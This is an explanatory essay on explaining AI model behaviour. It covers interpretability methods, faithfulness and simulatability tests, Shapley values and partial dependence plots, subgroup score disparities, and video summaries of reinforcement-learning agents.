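# Explaining AI model behaviour through pictures, summaries and stories: what they convey and what they miss

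## What would an explanation of a model's behaviour have to do?

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model produces the outputs it does, and it is always much smaller than the model. Lenders in the United States need such accounts because the law requires them to give reasons when they turn down an application. Doctors want them before relying on a diagnosis, and engineers want them to find the cause of an error. The research field, called explainable AI or interpretability, is older than the systems it now studies. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, used explicit rules and could justify a conclusion by displaying the rule it had applied. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that a modern neural network has no such rule to display.

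Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that people need explanations when they cannot write down in advance everything they want from a system. Nobody needs one for a machine that sorts letters by postal code, because mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that the machine works. But no one can list every situation a self-driving car will meet, or every way a credit score might discriminate, so no list of tests is complete and people have to check the system's reasoning instead. A model's behaviour is the outputs it gives across a range of inputs, including inputs nobody has tried yet, and a reader should learn something about those from an explanation too.

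### What is inside a model

A trained model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs fit the training data. Engineers choose the training procedure, but nobody decides what the resulting weights mean. A language model takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

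The network has layers of simple units, called neurons, between its input and output. A typical neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The numbers computed this way are the network's activations, which change with each input while the weights stay the same.

Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that have nothing obvious in common, which researchers call polysemanticity. This makes them hard to name. A neuron would be easy to name if its value were high whenever the word "blue" came up and near zero otherwise, and if raising it by hand pushed the output towards blue things. A popular conjecture, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network encodes more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction in the activations, meaning a particular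 mixture of many neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this as unproven for large language models, partly because polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks that have neurons to spare.

A feature of a network is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers think stands for one property of the input or the computation. (Confusingly, "feature" also means an item of the input, such as an applicant's income. Feature attribution, a score for each part of an input that tells how much it contributed to an output, takes its name from this other sense.)

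The usual tool for finding features of the first kind is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. That is, h ≈ Dz, where h is the list of activations, D is the dictionary, and z gives the strength of each entry. Standard training penalises the squared gap between h and Dz and the total size of the strengths in z. The second penalty keeps most of the strengths at zero. The entries have no labels, so someone still has to work out what each one responds to. Dz usually doesn't match h exactly, so part of the activations is missing before anyone starts to interpret them.

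### Why every usable explanation leaves things out

A model's weights are in one sense a complete explanation of it, but a person who read them all would still have no idea how the model would answer a given question. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had put the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on the website Hugging Face, where anyone may download them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model in the three-trillion-parameter class, so reading one weight a second without stopping would take about 95,000 years.

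A usable explanation has to leave out nearly everything. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation is an approximation of what the model does and loses information by definition, so it will fail to match the model on some inputs. On this view, the fact that an explanation is incomplete matters less than which parts are missing and whether the reader needed them.

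Some models are small enough for a person to follow directly. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree, whose output a person can work out by answering a series of yes-or-no questions. But even a decision tree takes a long time to read if it is deep.

### Numbers, pictures and words

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) lists the forms an explanation can take: statistical summaries, visualisations, text, formal arguments, and mixtures of these. Nearly all the explanations the public sees are numerical, visual, verbal, or a mixture, such as a chart with a caption.

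Scope cuts across the medium. A local explanation concerns one output, and a global one concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrated the local kind with the reasons for rejecting a particular loan application, and the global kind with the main features that govern how galaxies form. Between the two, Sokol and Flach place explanations of a cohort, a subgroup of cases. For a model that sorts hotel reviews into positive and negative, the combinations might look like this:

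| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | A score for each word of one review | The average score of each word over 10,000 reviews |
| Visual | One review with its most influential words shaded | A curve of the model's average output against the length of the review |
| Verbal | "Negative, because the guest complains about noise" | "Complaints about noise or dirt push the output towards negative" |

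The medium limits what an explanation can express. Sokol and Flach note that a plot can show at most three dimensions, or four if it is animated. A model may combine thousands of inputs. A sentence is a good way to state a condition ("only if the guest stayed more than one night") but a clumsy way to convey forty exact magnitudes. Numerical methods range from plain averages to Shapley values, which divide an output among the inputs by a rule from game theory.

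### A loan model with a condition in it

A lender's model might work by two rules. For applicants under 30, it approves the loan if and only if they earn at least 40,000 a year. For applicants of 30 or over, it approves the loan if and only if they have missed no payment in the past year. Raising a 25-year-old's income from 30,000 to 50,000 changes the output from refusal to approval, but the same change for a 45-year-old has no effect. The effect of income depends on age, which statisticians call an interaction.

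The structure of a model is how its inputs, internal parts and steps combine to produce its outputs, including interactions, conditions and order. The statement "age, income and missed payments matter" lists all the inputs to the lender's model but doesn't explain how they combine. Someone who knew only this could not tell which applicants would benefit from a pay rise.

We can also learn more from a model's structure than from its behaviour on any set of tests. Barez and colleagues warn that two models can give the same outputs but compute them in very different ways, one by a robust method and the other by a shortcut that breaks when circumstances change. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) use a light switch to distinguish two kinds of understanding. A person with functional understanding knows that flipping the switch lights the bulb, which is enough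 to use the light. A person with structural understanding knows that the switch closes a circuit and that the current heats the filament, and can apply this knowledge to other circuits.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers mostly relied on knowing a good explanation when they saw one, and sorted the alternative tests by the resources they require. The most demanding test gives explanations to real users doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. A less demanding test gives ordinary people a simplified task. The least demanding involves no people and computes a proxy for quality, which makes sense only if someone has shown that the proxy tracks what people need. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses this scheme. It places itself in the least demanding category and measures faithfulness,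 agreement with human annotations, simulatability and complexity separately.

Jacovi and Goldberg helped separate these measures by pointing out that many papers conflated faithfulness with plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. When the lender's model approves a 45-year-old who earns 12,000, the faithful explanation is that the applicant missed no payments and that income did not count, which many readers would find hard to believe. They would more readily believe a story about steady earnings, but it would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it.

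They concluded from this that a test of an explanation's faithfulness should not involve human judgement of its quality at all. People who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

The remaining option is to test the explanation on the model itself. A common test for feature attributions is erasure, in which the tester deletes parts of the input and observes how the output changes. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the parts the explanation selected remain, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those parts are removed and the rest is kept, so a large drop is good. The two measures can give conflicting results. For example, suppose a different lender's model approves anyone with either a guarantor or a house, and an applicant has both. An explanation that cites only the guarantor does perfectly on sufficiency,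 because the guarantor alone is enough for approval. It scores zero on comprehensiveness, the worst possible result here, because the model still approves the applicant for having a house.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that this is a general hazard. For any two of the measures sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, there are cases in which one rates explanation A higher and the other rates explanation B higher. Infidelity is measured by perturbing the input and comparing the change in output that the attribution scores imply with the change that occurs. The paper attributes the disagreement to "faithful" being only partly specified. A tester still has to decide what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. The paper applies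 this analysis to the notices that American lenders must send to refused applicants, using a bank's proposed procedure for picking the reasons. The legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices and left others open, so two careful auditors could presumably still disagree about the same notice.

Interactions between parts of an input pose a further problem. Jacovi and Goldberg found that heatmaps and similar explanations rely on the assumption that each part contributes independently, and the loan model is designed to violate that assumption.

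### Simulatability

An explanation can also be judged by what it lets the reader do. One measure is simulatability, which is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In their version of counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to state what change to the input would alter that output. Later researchers mostly change the input themselves and ask the person to predict the model's new output.

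*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, then guesses how the model will answer the changed question. The predictor then guesses again after seeing the explanation. The explanation's score is the gain in accuracy. For example, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) change "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to ask about a sports car.

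How well a reader predicts the model's behaviour depends heavily on which change to the input is tested. Suppose the loan model refuses a 25-year-old who earns 30,000 and has missed no payments, and the explanation reads "income below 40,000". A reader will correctly predict that a rise to 50,000 brings approval. The reader will also predict a refusal for the same applicant at 45, but the model would approve that application. The result also depends on who the reader is. When Hong and Roth used language models as the predictors, explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 0.31 on average and the stronger model's by about 0.15, because the stronger model predicted better without an explanation. Language models cost less than people in these tests, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can predict the model's behaviour without using the explanation.

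Researchers do not quite agree on how simulatability relates to faithfulness. Hong and Roth follow earlier work in treating simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, while *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* presents it as a measure of usefulness rather than internal faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of an imaginary system that explains a text model's answers with a heatmap over the words supports keeping the two apart. The heatmap highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and distrust the silly ones, so they make better decisions. Yet every heatmap is false, because the highlighted text had nothing to do with the answer. The system would even pass a forward simulation test on yes-or-no questions, because a reader who knows the right answer and sees highlighted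 commas can work out that the model gave the other one. But the heatmap would not help the reader predict the model's answer to a changed question.

### Coverage and causal intervention

An explanation can also be true but cover little of a model's behaviour. Suppose it is correct to say, "Among applicants under 30, the model approves those with incomes of at least 40,000 and refuses the rest." If a fifth of applicants are under 30, this doesn't explain how the model treats the other four fifths. Coverage is the share of the behaviour that an explanation accounts for, and testing only for accuracy rewards explanations with low coverage. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests each explanation on the claims it makes. It acknowledges that an explanation stating a few simple behaviours may face easier tests than one describing a broad policy, so it reports informativeness as a separate score.

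The remaining test, causal intervention, applies to explanations that mention the inside of the model. The researcher changes an internal part and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Suppose a neural network has learned the two loan rules, and a researcher believes that a certain feature in its activations represents "under 30". If the researcher is right, suppressing that feature while the network processes the 25-year-old with no missed payments should turn the refusal into an approval. It should not change decisions about 45-year-olds, and suppressing a random direction of similar size should have much less effect.

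Barez and colleagues split the test into quantities that a researcher can compute. Necessity is the fraction of the model's performance on a task that disappears when the researcher knocks out a given part. Sufficiency, in this causal sense, is the fraction that remains when they knock out everything else. Specificity compares the effect on the task with the effect on other tasks, since damage to almost any large part of a network will worsen performance on some task.

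Changing a model's behaviour by intervening on a feature is stronger evidence than a correlation between the feature and a topic, but it is still limited. Researchers have found a direction in language models' activations that can be adjusted to make the models more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show the direction is the only or complete representation of refusal in a model. A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because many behaviours run along several redundant pathways, and disabling one may change little even when the network uses it.

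## What do numerical summaries average away?

The most common numerical summary of a model is a single score, such as the percentage of test cases it gets right. Suppose nine tenths of the cases in a test come from one group of people, and a model gets 99% of that group's cases right but only 59% of everyone else's. Its score is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%. A model that gets 95% of the cases right in each group has the same score. People in the smaller group would much prefer the second model, but they can't identify it from the scores.

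In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps of this kind in a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Its accuracy on 22,281 test images was 0.87, but its sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts it detected, was only 0.47. Most of the images showed no enlarged heart, so a model could reach a similar accuracy by never reporting one.

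The researchers then grouped the images by recorded facts such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray, and the model's accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across these groups. They also used an algorithm that clusters images which neural networks represent in similar ways. Across the 15 groups it found, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 and sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.98. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model labelled nearly every image as showing an enlarged heart, and it was right 61% of the time because about 61% of the images did show one.

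Some of this spread, perhaps much of it, comes from the method. The clustering used the model's predictions, and a group made up mostly of positive predictions is bound to have high sensitivity. The groups based on recorded facts don't have this problem, and their sensitivities still ranged from 0.39 to 0.60.

The obvious remedy is to report a score for each group, but leaderboards of language models rarely do this, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). *meval* (2025), which presents a statistical toolbox for such breakdowns, warns that they are hard to do rigorously. One difficulty is that small groups give unreliable scores. For example, Bissoto and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 0.39, give or take 0.25, for the 1,696 X-rays with a collapsed lung.

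A remedy that takes less work is to publish a second number alongside the score. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) proposed one called harmony, which measures how evenly a model's performance is spread over the subject areas of a test. It weights each area by its size, shrinks the weight of any area whose accuracy is far from the average, and computes the entropy of the resulting weights on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, the model with accuracies of 99% and 59% has a harmony of 0.17, and the model with 95% on both groups has 0.47. The second model is well below 1 despite its equal accuracies because harmony is also low when one area makes up most of the test.

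Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed harmony for 36 language models on 19 multiple-choice tests. Removing overly similar questions barely changed the scores on high-harmony tests but shifted them significantly on low-harmony ones such as PubMedQA, a set of medical questions. Low harmony is a reason to distrust a score, but it doesn't show which questions the model gets wrong.

### Shapley values, importance charts and partial dependence

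An accuracy score also doesn't show how the model uses its inputs. The best-known numerical method for describing this is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the payout is the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

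Imagine that we know nothing about a loan applicant, so our best guess at the model's output is its average over all applicants. We then learn the applicant's age, income and missed payments one at a time, and revise the guess after each. Each input gets credit for the revision it causes. The size of the revision can depend on the order in which we learn things, so the rule averages the credit over every possible order:

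φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have this applicant's values and the others vary. The second bracket is how much that average changes when we also learn input i, and the first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

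Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only values that meet three conditions: the values for a case add up to the payout, missing inputs get zero, and an input's value doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of inputs. The proof only covers explanations that give each input one number and add the numbers up, so it doesn't show that such a sum describes the model well.

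A Shapley value is a local explanation. To get a global one, people usually average the absolute Shapley values of each input over all the training cases and draw the results as a bar chart, with the longest bar at the top. They drop the signs so that positive and negative values don't cancel out. The SHAP package offers this chart, and Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, found that all ten developers they interviewed used it in their work.

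The partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is a curve of the model's average output against one input. To draw it for income, we take the records of all past applicants, set everyone's income to 20,000, run the model and average its outputs. Then we do the same with 30,000, 40,000 and so on. In symbols, the height of the curve at the value x is

PD(x) = (1/N) Σₖ f(x, cₖ)

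where N is the number of records and cₖ stands for everything else in record k.

The lender's model from the previous section approves applicants under 30 if they earn at least 40,000, and does not use income for anyone else. If a fifth of applicants are under 30, the partial dependence plot of income is flat except for a step at 40,000, where the approval rate rises by 20 percentage points. Earning 40,000 decides the outcome for that fifth of applicants and makes no difference to the rest. The plot shows only the average, so a reader would naturally conclude that earning 40,000 improves anyone's chances a little.

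### Two models with the same importance chart

Two small models illustrate what an average can lose. Let x1 and x2 be independent inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. One model multiplies them, f = x1·x2, and the other averages them, g = (x1 + x2)/2. Both have an average output of 0.

Both models output 1 at the input (1, 1), so x1 and x2 share a total credit of 1. For f, learning that x1 = 1 leaves the guess at 0, because x2 is still equally likely to make the product 1 or −1. Learning x2 as well raises the guess to 1, so x2 gets all the credit. In the other order x1 gets all the credit, so each input's average, which is its Shapley value, is 1/2. For g, each input raises the guess by 1/2 in either order, so the Shapley values are also 1/2 each.

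The same calculation at the other three inputs gives values of 1/2 or −1/2. The mean absolute Shapley value is therefore 1/2 for each input of each model, so the two importance charts are identical. A sentence based on either chart, such as "both inputs matter equally", would also be true of both models.

But if x2 changes from 1 to −1 while x1 stays at 1, the output of f drops to −1 and the output of g drops to 0. A reader who has seen only the output and the Shapley values at (1, 1) can't predict which of these will happen.

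Other ways of presenting the same two models do separate them:

| What the reader sees | f = x1·x2 | g = (x1 + x2)/2 | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance chart | Two bars of 1/2 | Two bars of 1/2 | No |
| Shapley values at (1, 1) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | No |
| Shapley values at (1, −1) | −1/2 and −1/2 | 1/2 and −1/2 | Yes |
| Partial dependence plot of x1 | Flat at 0 | Rises from −1/2 to 1/2 | Yes |
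| Shapley value of x1 plotted against x1, for all cases | Both 1/2 and −1/2 at each value of x1 | −1/2 at x1 = −1, and 1/2 at x1 = 1 | Yes |
| A separate curve against x1 for each value of x2 | One rises and one falls | Both rise, in parallel | Yes |

The partial dependence plot distinguishes the models, but it is misleading about f. At either value of x1, the outputs of f average to 0 because x2 is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The plot is therefore a flat line, as it would be for a model that always outputs 0. It is more useful alongside the importance chart. If the inputs are independent, an input with a long bar and a completely flat curve must interact with at least one other input, although neither picture shows which.

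*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) solves this problem by drawing a separate curve for each case in the data, showing how the output for that case would change with the input. The partial dependence plot is the average of these curves. If the curves are all parallel, the input doesn't interact with any other.

They tried this on a model that predicts house prices in areas of Boston. The partial dependence plot for the age of the homes was almost flat, with perhaps a slight decline, but the individual curves spread out in both directions. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms suggested why, since the predicted price tended to rise with age where homes had more rooms than the median and to fall where they had fewer.

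Shapley values don't cancel out like this, but they mix an input's own effect with its share of any interactions. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example x1 + 2·x2·x3, where the inputs are independent and average 0. At (1, 1, 1), all three inputs have a Shapley value of 1. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 1, which matches its Shapley value. Setting x2 to 0 lowers it by 2, because the whole product disappears, including the half counted in x3's value. For reasons like this, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers Shapley values conceptually limited for any model that does more than add up separate effects, even when the inputs are independent.

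### Correlated inputs

Inputs are rarely independent in real data, which makes v(S) ambiguous. When we know some of an applicant's details, we can let the others vary over all applicants (the marginal version) or only over applicants who share the known details (the conditional version). Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent. They want anyone who publishes attributions to state which version they used, along with several other choices that make attribution methods disagree.

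Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how much the marginal and conditional versions of Shapley values can differ. Suppose x1 is 0 or 1 with equal chance, x2 is an exact copy of x1, and the model outputs x1. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so there is 1/2 to divide between the inputs. The marginal version assigns all of it to x1. In the conditional version, learning x2 reveals x1, so it raises the expected output as much as learning x1 would. Each input therefore gets 1/4, although the model never uses x2.

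Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but it is hard to compute, so they approximated it by treating the inputs as independent, which amounts to using the marginal version. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version should have been the definition, because changing an input the model doesn't use can't change its output.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues think that the choice depends on what the reader wants to know, and they tested this on two problems. The first used a model that predicted borrowers' risk of default. For each borrower, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and, starting from the top, replaced up to ten with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking, so that ranking would be more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

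For the second problem, they took data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 than the marginal ranking did. Their model tended to pick one gene from a correlated group, and the marginal ranking assigned no importance to the others, even though they might have been the real causes.

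The marginal version therefore seems better for understanding the model itself. Chen and colleagues prefer it for most uses of explainable AI, but they mention one use for the conditional version. They trained a model to predict deaths without giving it people's body mass index (BMI), and BMI still received conditional credit because it correlates with inputs the model did use, such as waist circumference. If the omitted input were race, an auditor might want to know that the model could be relying on substitutes for it.

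Like partial dependence plots, the marginal version has the drawback of running the model on combinations of values that never occur. If a model uses weight and BMI as separate inputs, the calculation may combine a weight of 120 kilograms with a BMI of 19, which would require a person two and a half metres tall. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, warn that the model had little or no training data in such regions, so its outputs there are very uncertain. The average still counts these outputs as much as those for realistic combinations.

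One alternative, the accumulated local effects plot, divides the range of an input into narrow intervals, moves each case only from one end of its own interval to the other, and adds up the average changes. This mostly avoids unrealistic cases such as the two-and-a-half-metre people. But Molnar and colleagues point out that the plot still shows an average, so interactions can cancel out in it too.

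### What it costs to put the interactions back

The most direct way to restore an interaction is to give it its own number. For two inputs, this number is v(both) − v(x1) − v(x2) + v(neither). At (1, 1) it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for f, and 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = 0 for g. With an extra bar for the pair, the two models would no longer look the same.

A complete list needs a bar for every combination of inputs, which makes 2ⁿ bars for n inputs, or 1,024 for ten inputs and more than a billion for thirty. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) treats this as a trade-off, because the complete list is both the most faithful explanation and the most complex. According to *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026), researchers have mostly settled for small combinations. Even so, thirty inputs have 435 pairs, which is already a lot to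 read.

Values for pairs can also hide interactions among three inputs. The Shapley–Taylor index, a standard way to calculate values for pairs, divides any three-way interaction among the pairs it contains. For example, suppose two models compute x1·x2·x3 and (x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3)/3, where each input is 1 or −1 with equal chance. At (1, 1, 1), both models output 1, and for both the index gives 0 to every single input and 1/3 to every pair. But if x3 changes to −1, the first model outputs −1 and the second outputs −1/3.

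Another approach is to draw the simple plots separately for different subgroups. Two plots of income are enough for the lender's model, one with a full step at 40,000 for applicants under 30 and a flat one for everyone else. Together they are exactly right, whereas the single plot was wrong about every applicant.

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that finds the right subgroups automatically. It repeatedly splits the data, for example at a certain age, to make the individual curves within each part as similar as possible. In a model of bicycle rentals, for instance, the effect of the hour of the day differs between working days and other days. A single curve for the hour therefore represents many individual days badly, and separate curves for the two types of day describe the model better.

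This works well for a few inputs, but Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that a model with many could require hundreds of plots. Molnar and colleagues mention a study that predicted personality from 1,821 measures of smartphone use. Plotting the partial dependence for each measure would take 1,821 plots, and plotting every pair would take about 1.66 million more. Molnar and colleagues suggest shortening the explanation by merging inputs into meaningful groups, such as app use and music listening, and calculating one importance score per group, which averages over even more.

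A modest compromise is to add one number per input that measures its interactions. The H-statistic, which Herbinger and colleagues describe, is based on the share of the variation in a model's output that comes from interactions between one input and all the others. It is 1 for both inputs of f and 0 for both inputs of g. A reader can trust the partial dependence plot a little more when the value is near 0 and needs more plots when it is high. However, there is no agreed threshold for "high", and the H-statistic has the same problem with impossible combinations.

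### Developers who saw four summaries instead of one

Okeson and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington studied what developers would do with more than one summary. They objected to the standard importance chart because a mean can be the same whether an input matters a little in every case or enormously in a few.

A model trained on 1994 US census data predicted whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. In the standard chart, which ranks inputs by their mean absolute Shapley value, capital gains came third with 0.73, but they were among the three most important inputs for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by the mean but second by range, the gap between an input's highest and lowest Shapley values, because a few people had extremely large losses.

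In the summer of 2020, seven of the ten developers from the earlier interviews took part in a second study, in sessions of about an hour each. Four examined the census model, and the three who worked most regularly with medical data examined a model that predicts the risk of death. Each participant first saw a notebook with the standard importance chart and detailed plots of the Shapley values. They described what they thought the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone who wasn't a machine-learning developer, and what they would do next to debug it.

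They then answered the same questions with a second notebook, which added three rankings. These used the range, the range without the most extreme 5% at each end, and the share of cases in which an input was among the top three.

With the first notebook, most participants described the model in terms of a few inputs near the top of the chart. The second notebook made them less certain of those answers and more aware of how intricate the model's behaviour was. One was "not sure which one to trust" among the four charts. Five of the seven said they would investigate inputs whose rank changed from chart to chart, to learn about the model or to start debugging it. One participant followed up the ranking based on how often each input was among the top three, and noticed patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible and probably meant the data were missing or wrong.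 Three participants looked for inputs that ranked highly in every chart, and two of them described this as flattening the charts back into a single list.

This is a small study of experienced users, and everyone saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of the change may have come from looking at the model for longer. Okeson and colleagues also didn't measure whether the second set of answers was more accurate or whether participants could predict the model's outputs better. The participants' doubts do seem justified for capital gains, where the standard chart gives a poor idea of how often the input matters.

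However, more rankings of this type would not reveal interactions. The models f and g tie on all four rankings because every input has a mean absolute Shapley value of 1/2, a range of 1 with or without the extremes, and a place in the top three in every case. The detailed plots would have distinguished f from g, and participants had such plots for their own model from the start. Okeson and colleagues concluded that the information in these plots was not noticeable enough to curb the participants' overconfidence.

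The participants complained most often about time. One said the exercise had made them think they should be more vigilant, but that it would be easy to skip the extra charts in industry, where people are often short of time.

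## Can selected examples or a written profile represent how a system behaves?

We can show people a few selected examples of a model's outputs instead of an average. This suits agents, which are systems that take one action after another, such as programs that play a game or drive a simulated car. Many agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and receive numerical rewards. The result is a policy, a rule that determines what the agent does in each state it might encounter.

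A full recording of an agent is tedious to watch, and viewers may give up before anything interesting happens. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) compared summarising an agent's behaviour to sports scouting, where agencies cut a player's games down to a short video.

### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

The method uses the agent's Q-values. Q(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in state s. HIGHLIGHTS defines the importance of a state as the gap between the best and the worst action:

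I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Suppose an agent is playing Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase it. In an empty corridor, the agent might expect to score another 310 points if it goes left and 300 if it goes right, so the importance is 10. Next to a ghost, it might expect 300 if it flees and 40 if it moves towards the ghost. The importance is then 260, which makes this moment a much better candidate for the video.

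The program runs 50 games and calculates the importance of every state. It keeps five clips of 40 states each, including the ten states after the important one. Once it has five, it replaces the least important state it has kept only when it finds a more important one. After each addition, it skips 50 states so that the clips don't overlap.

All five clips might show narrow escapes from ghosts. To make this less likely, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the video, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. This gives less dramatic moments a chance to stay in the video.

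Amir and Amir tested the method on three Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched pairs of videos and chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better one. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. Clips from the start of play produced the worst results and were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the weakest. Participants often described the best agent as risky, probably because it took more chances early on. In a second study, with 48 people, the diverse variant worked better than the original for the hardest pair to compare, the two weaker agents.

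People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When the first group compared the two better agents, they were right significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers thought a short video was enough because they didn't know what it left out.

### Agents that look alike on video

HIGHLIGHTS is less useful for comparing two fairly good agents. They will probably rate the same states as important, such as having a ghost close behind, and take the same sensible action there. One may still be much better than the other in the thousands of less dramatic states that neither video includes. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) addresses this problem with a method that looks for states where the two agents would act differently.

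One agent plays, and at every state the program checks what the second agent would have done. Where they differ, the second agent plays on from that state for a few steps. The program records both continuations, returns the second agent to the point of disagreement, and carries on. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed, because the agent in control determines which states come up.

Most disagreements are trivial. One car may overtake on the left and another on the right, but both end up in the same place. The program therefore ranks each disagreement by how far apart the outcomes are:

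Importance = |V(s₁) − V(s₂)|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the states the two agents have reached after the same number of steps. V(s) is the sum of both agents' valuations of state s. The program rescales these valuations before adding them because the agents' Q-values may be on different scales.

Amitai and Amir compared HIGHLIGHTS videos with videos of agents' disagreements in Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. Their three agents averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points, and 74 participants tried to identify the better agent in each pair. Those who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos struggled, while those who watched disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs. Several people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because of a single clip in which the frog hopped back and forth between logs. Part of the improvement may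 have come from the layout, since the disagreement videos showed both agents on screen at once.

The results were weaker in a second study, where 45 people judged the driving habits of agents on a simulated highway. Disagreement videos had a significant advantage in only one comparison, mostly by luck. One agent was trained to keep its distance, but the five clips in its HIGHLIGHTS video happened to show it only in the bottom lane, which the other agent preferred. With so few clips, a coincidence like this can easily give the wrong impression.

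### How viewers fill in the rest

A clip shows what the agent did in one situation, and viewers have to infer what it would do in others. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, considered two ways of doing this. Viewers may imitate, expecting the agent to act as it did in the most similar example, or they may infer the agent's goal and then work out which action would achieve it. The researchers built a simulated viewer of each kind and selected examples to suit it.

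A summary designed for one simulated viewer usually worked badly for the other. The researchers picked test questions that preserved this gap. On those questions, the simulated viewers were right 67% to 100% of the time with the summary designed for them and 11% to 33% of the time with the other summary.

The researchers then gave the same questions to 147 people, each of whom saw one type of summary for one of two agents. The first agent chose drugs for simulated HIV patients. For this agent, 78% of participants described comparing new patients with similar examples, and only one participant described inferring a goal. As expected from the simulations, people did better with the summary designed for imitation, correctly predicting 45% of the agent's actions, compared with 33% for the other summary and 25% for guessing.

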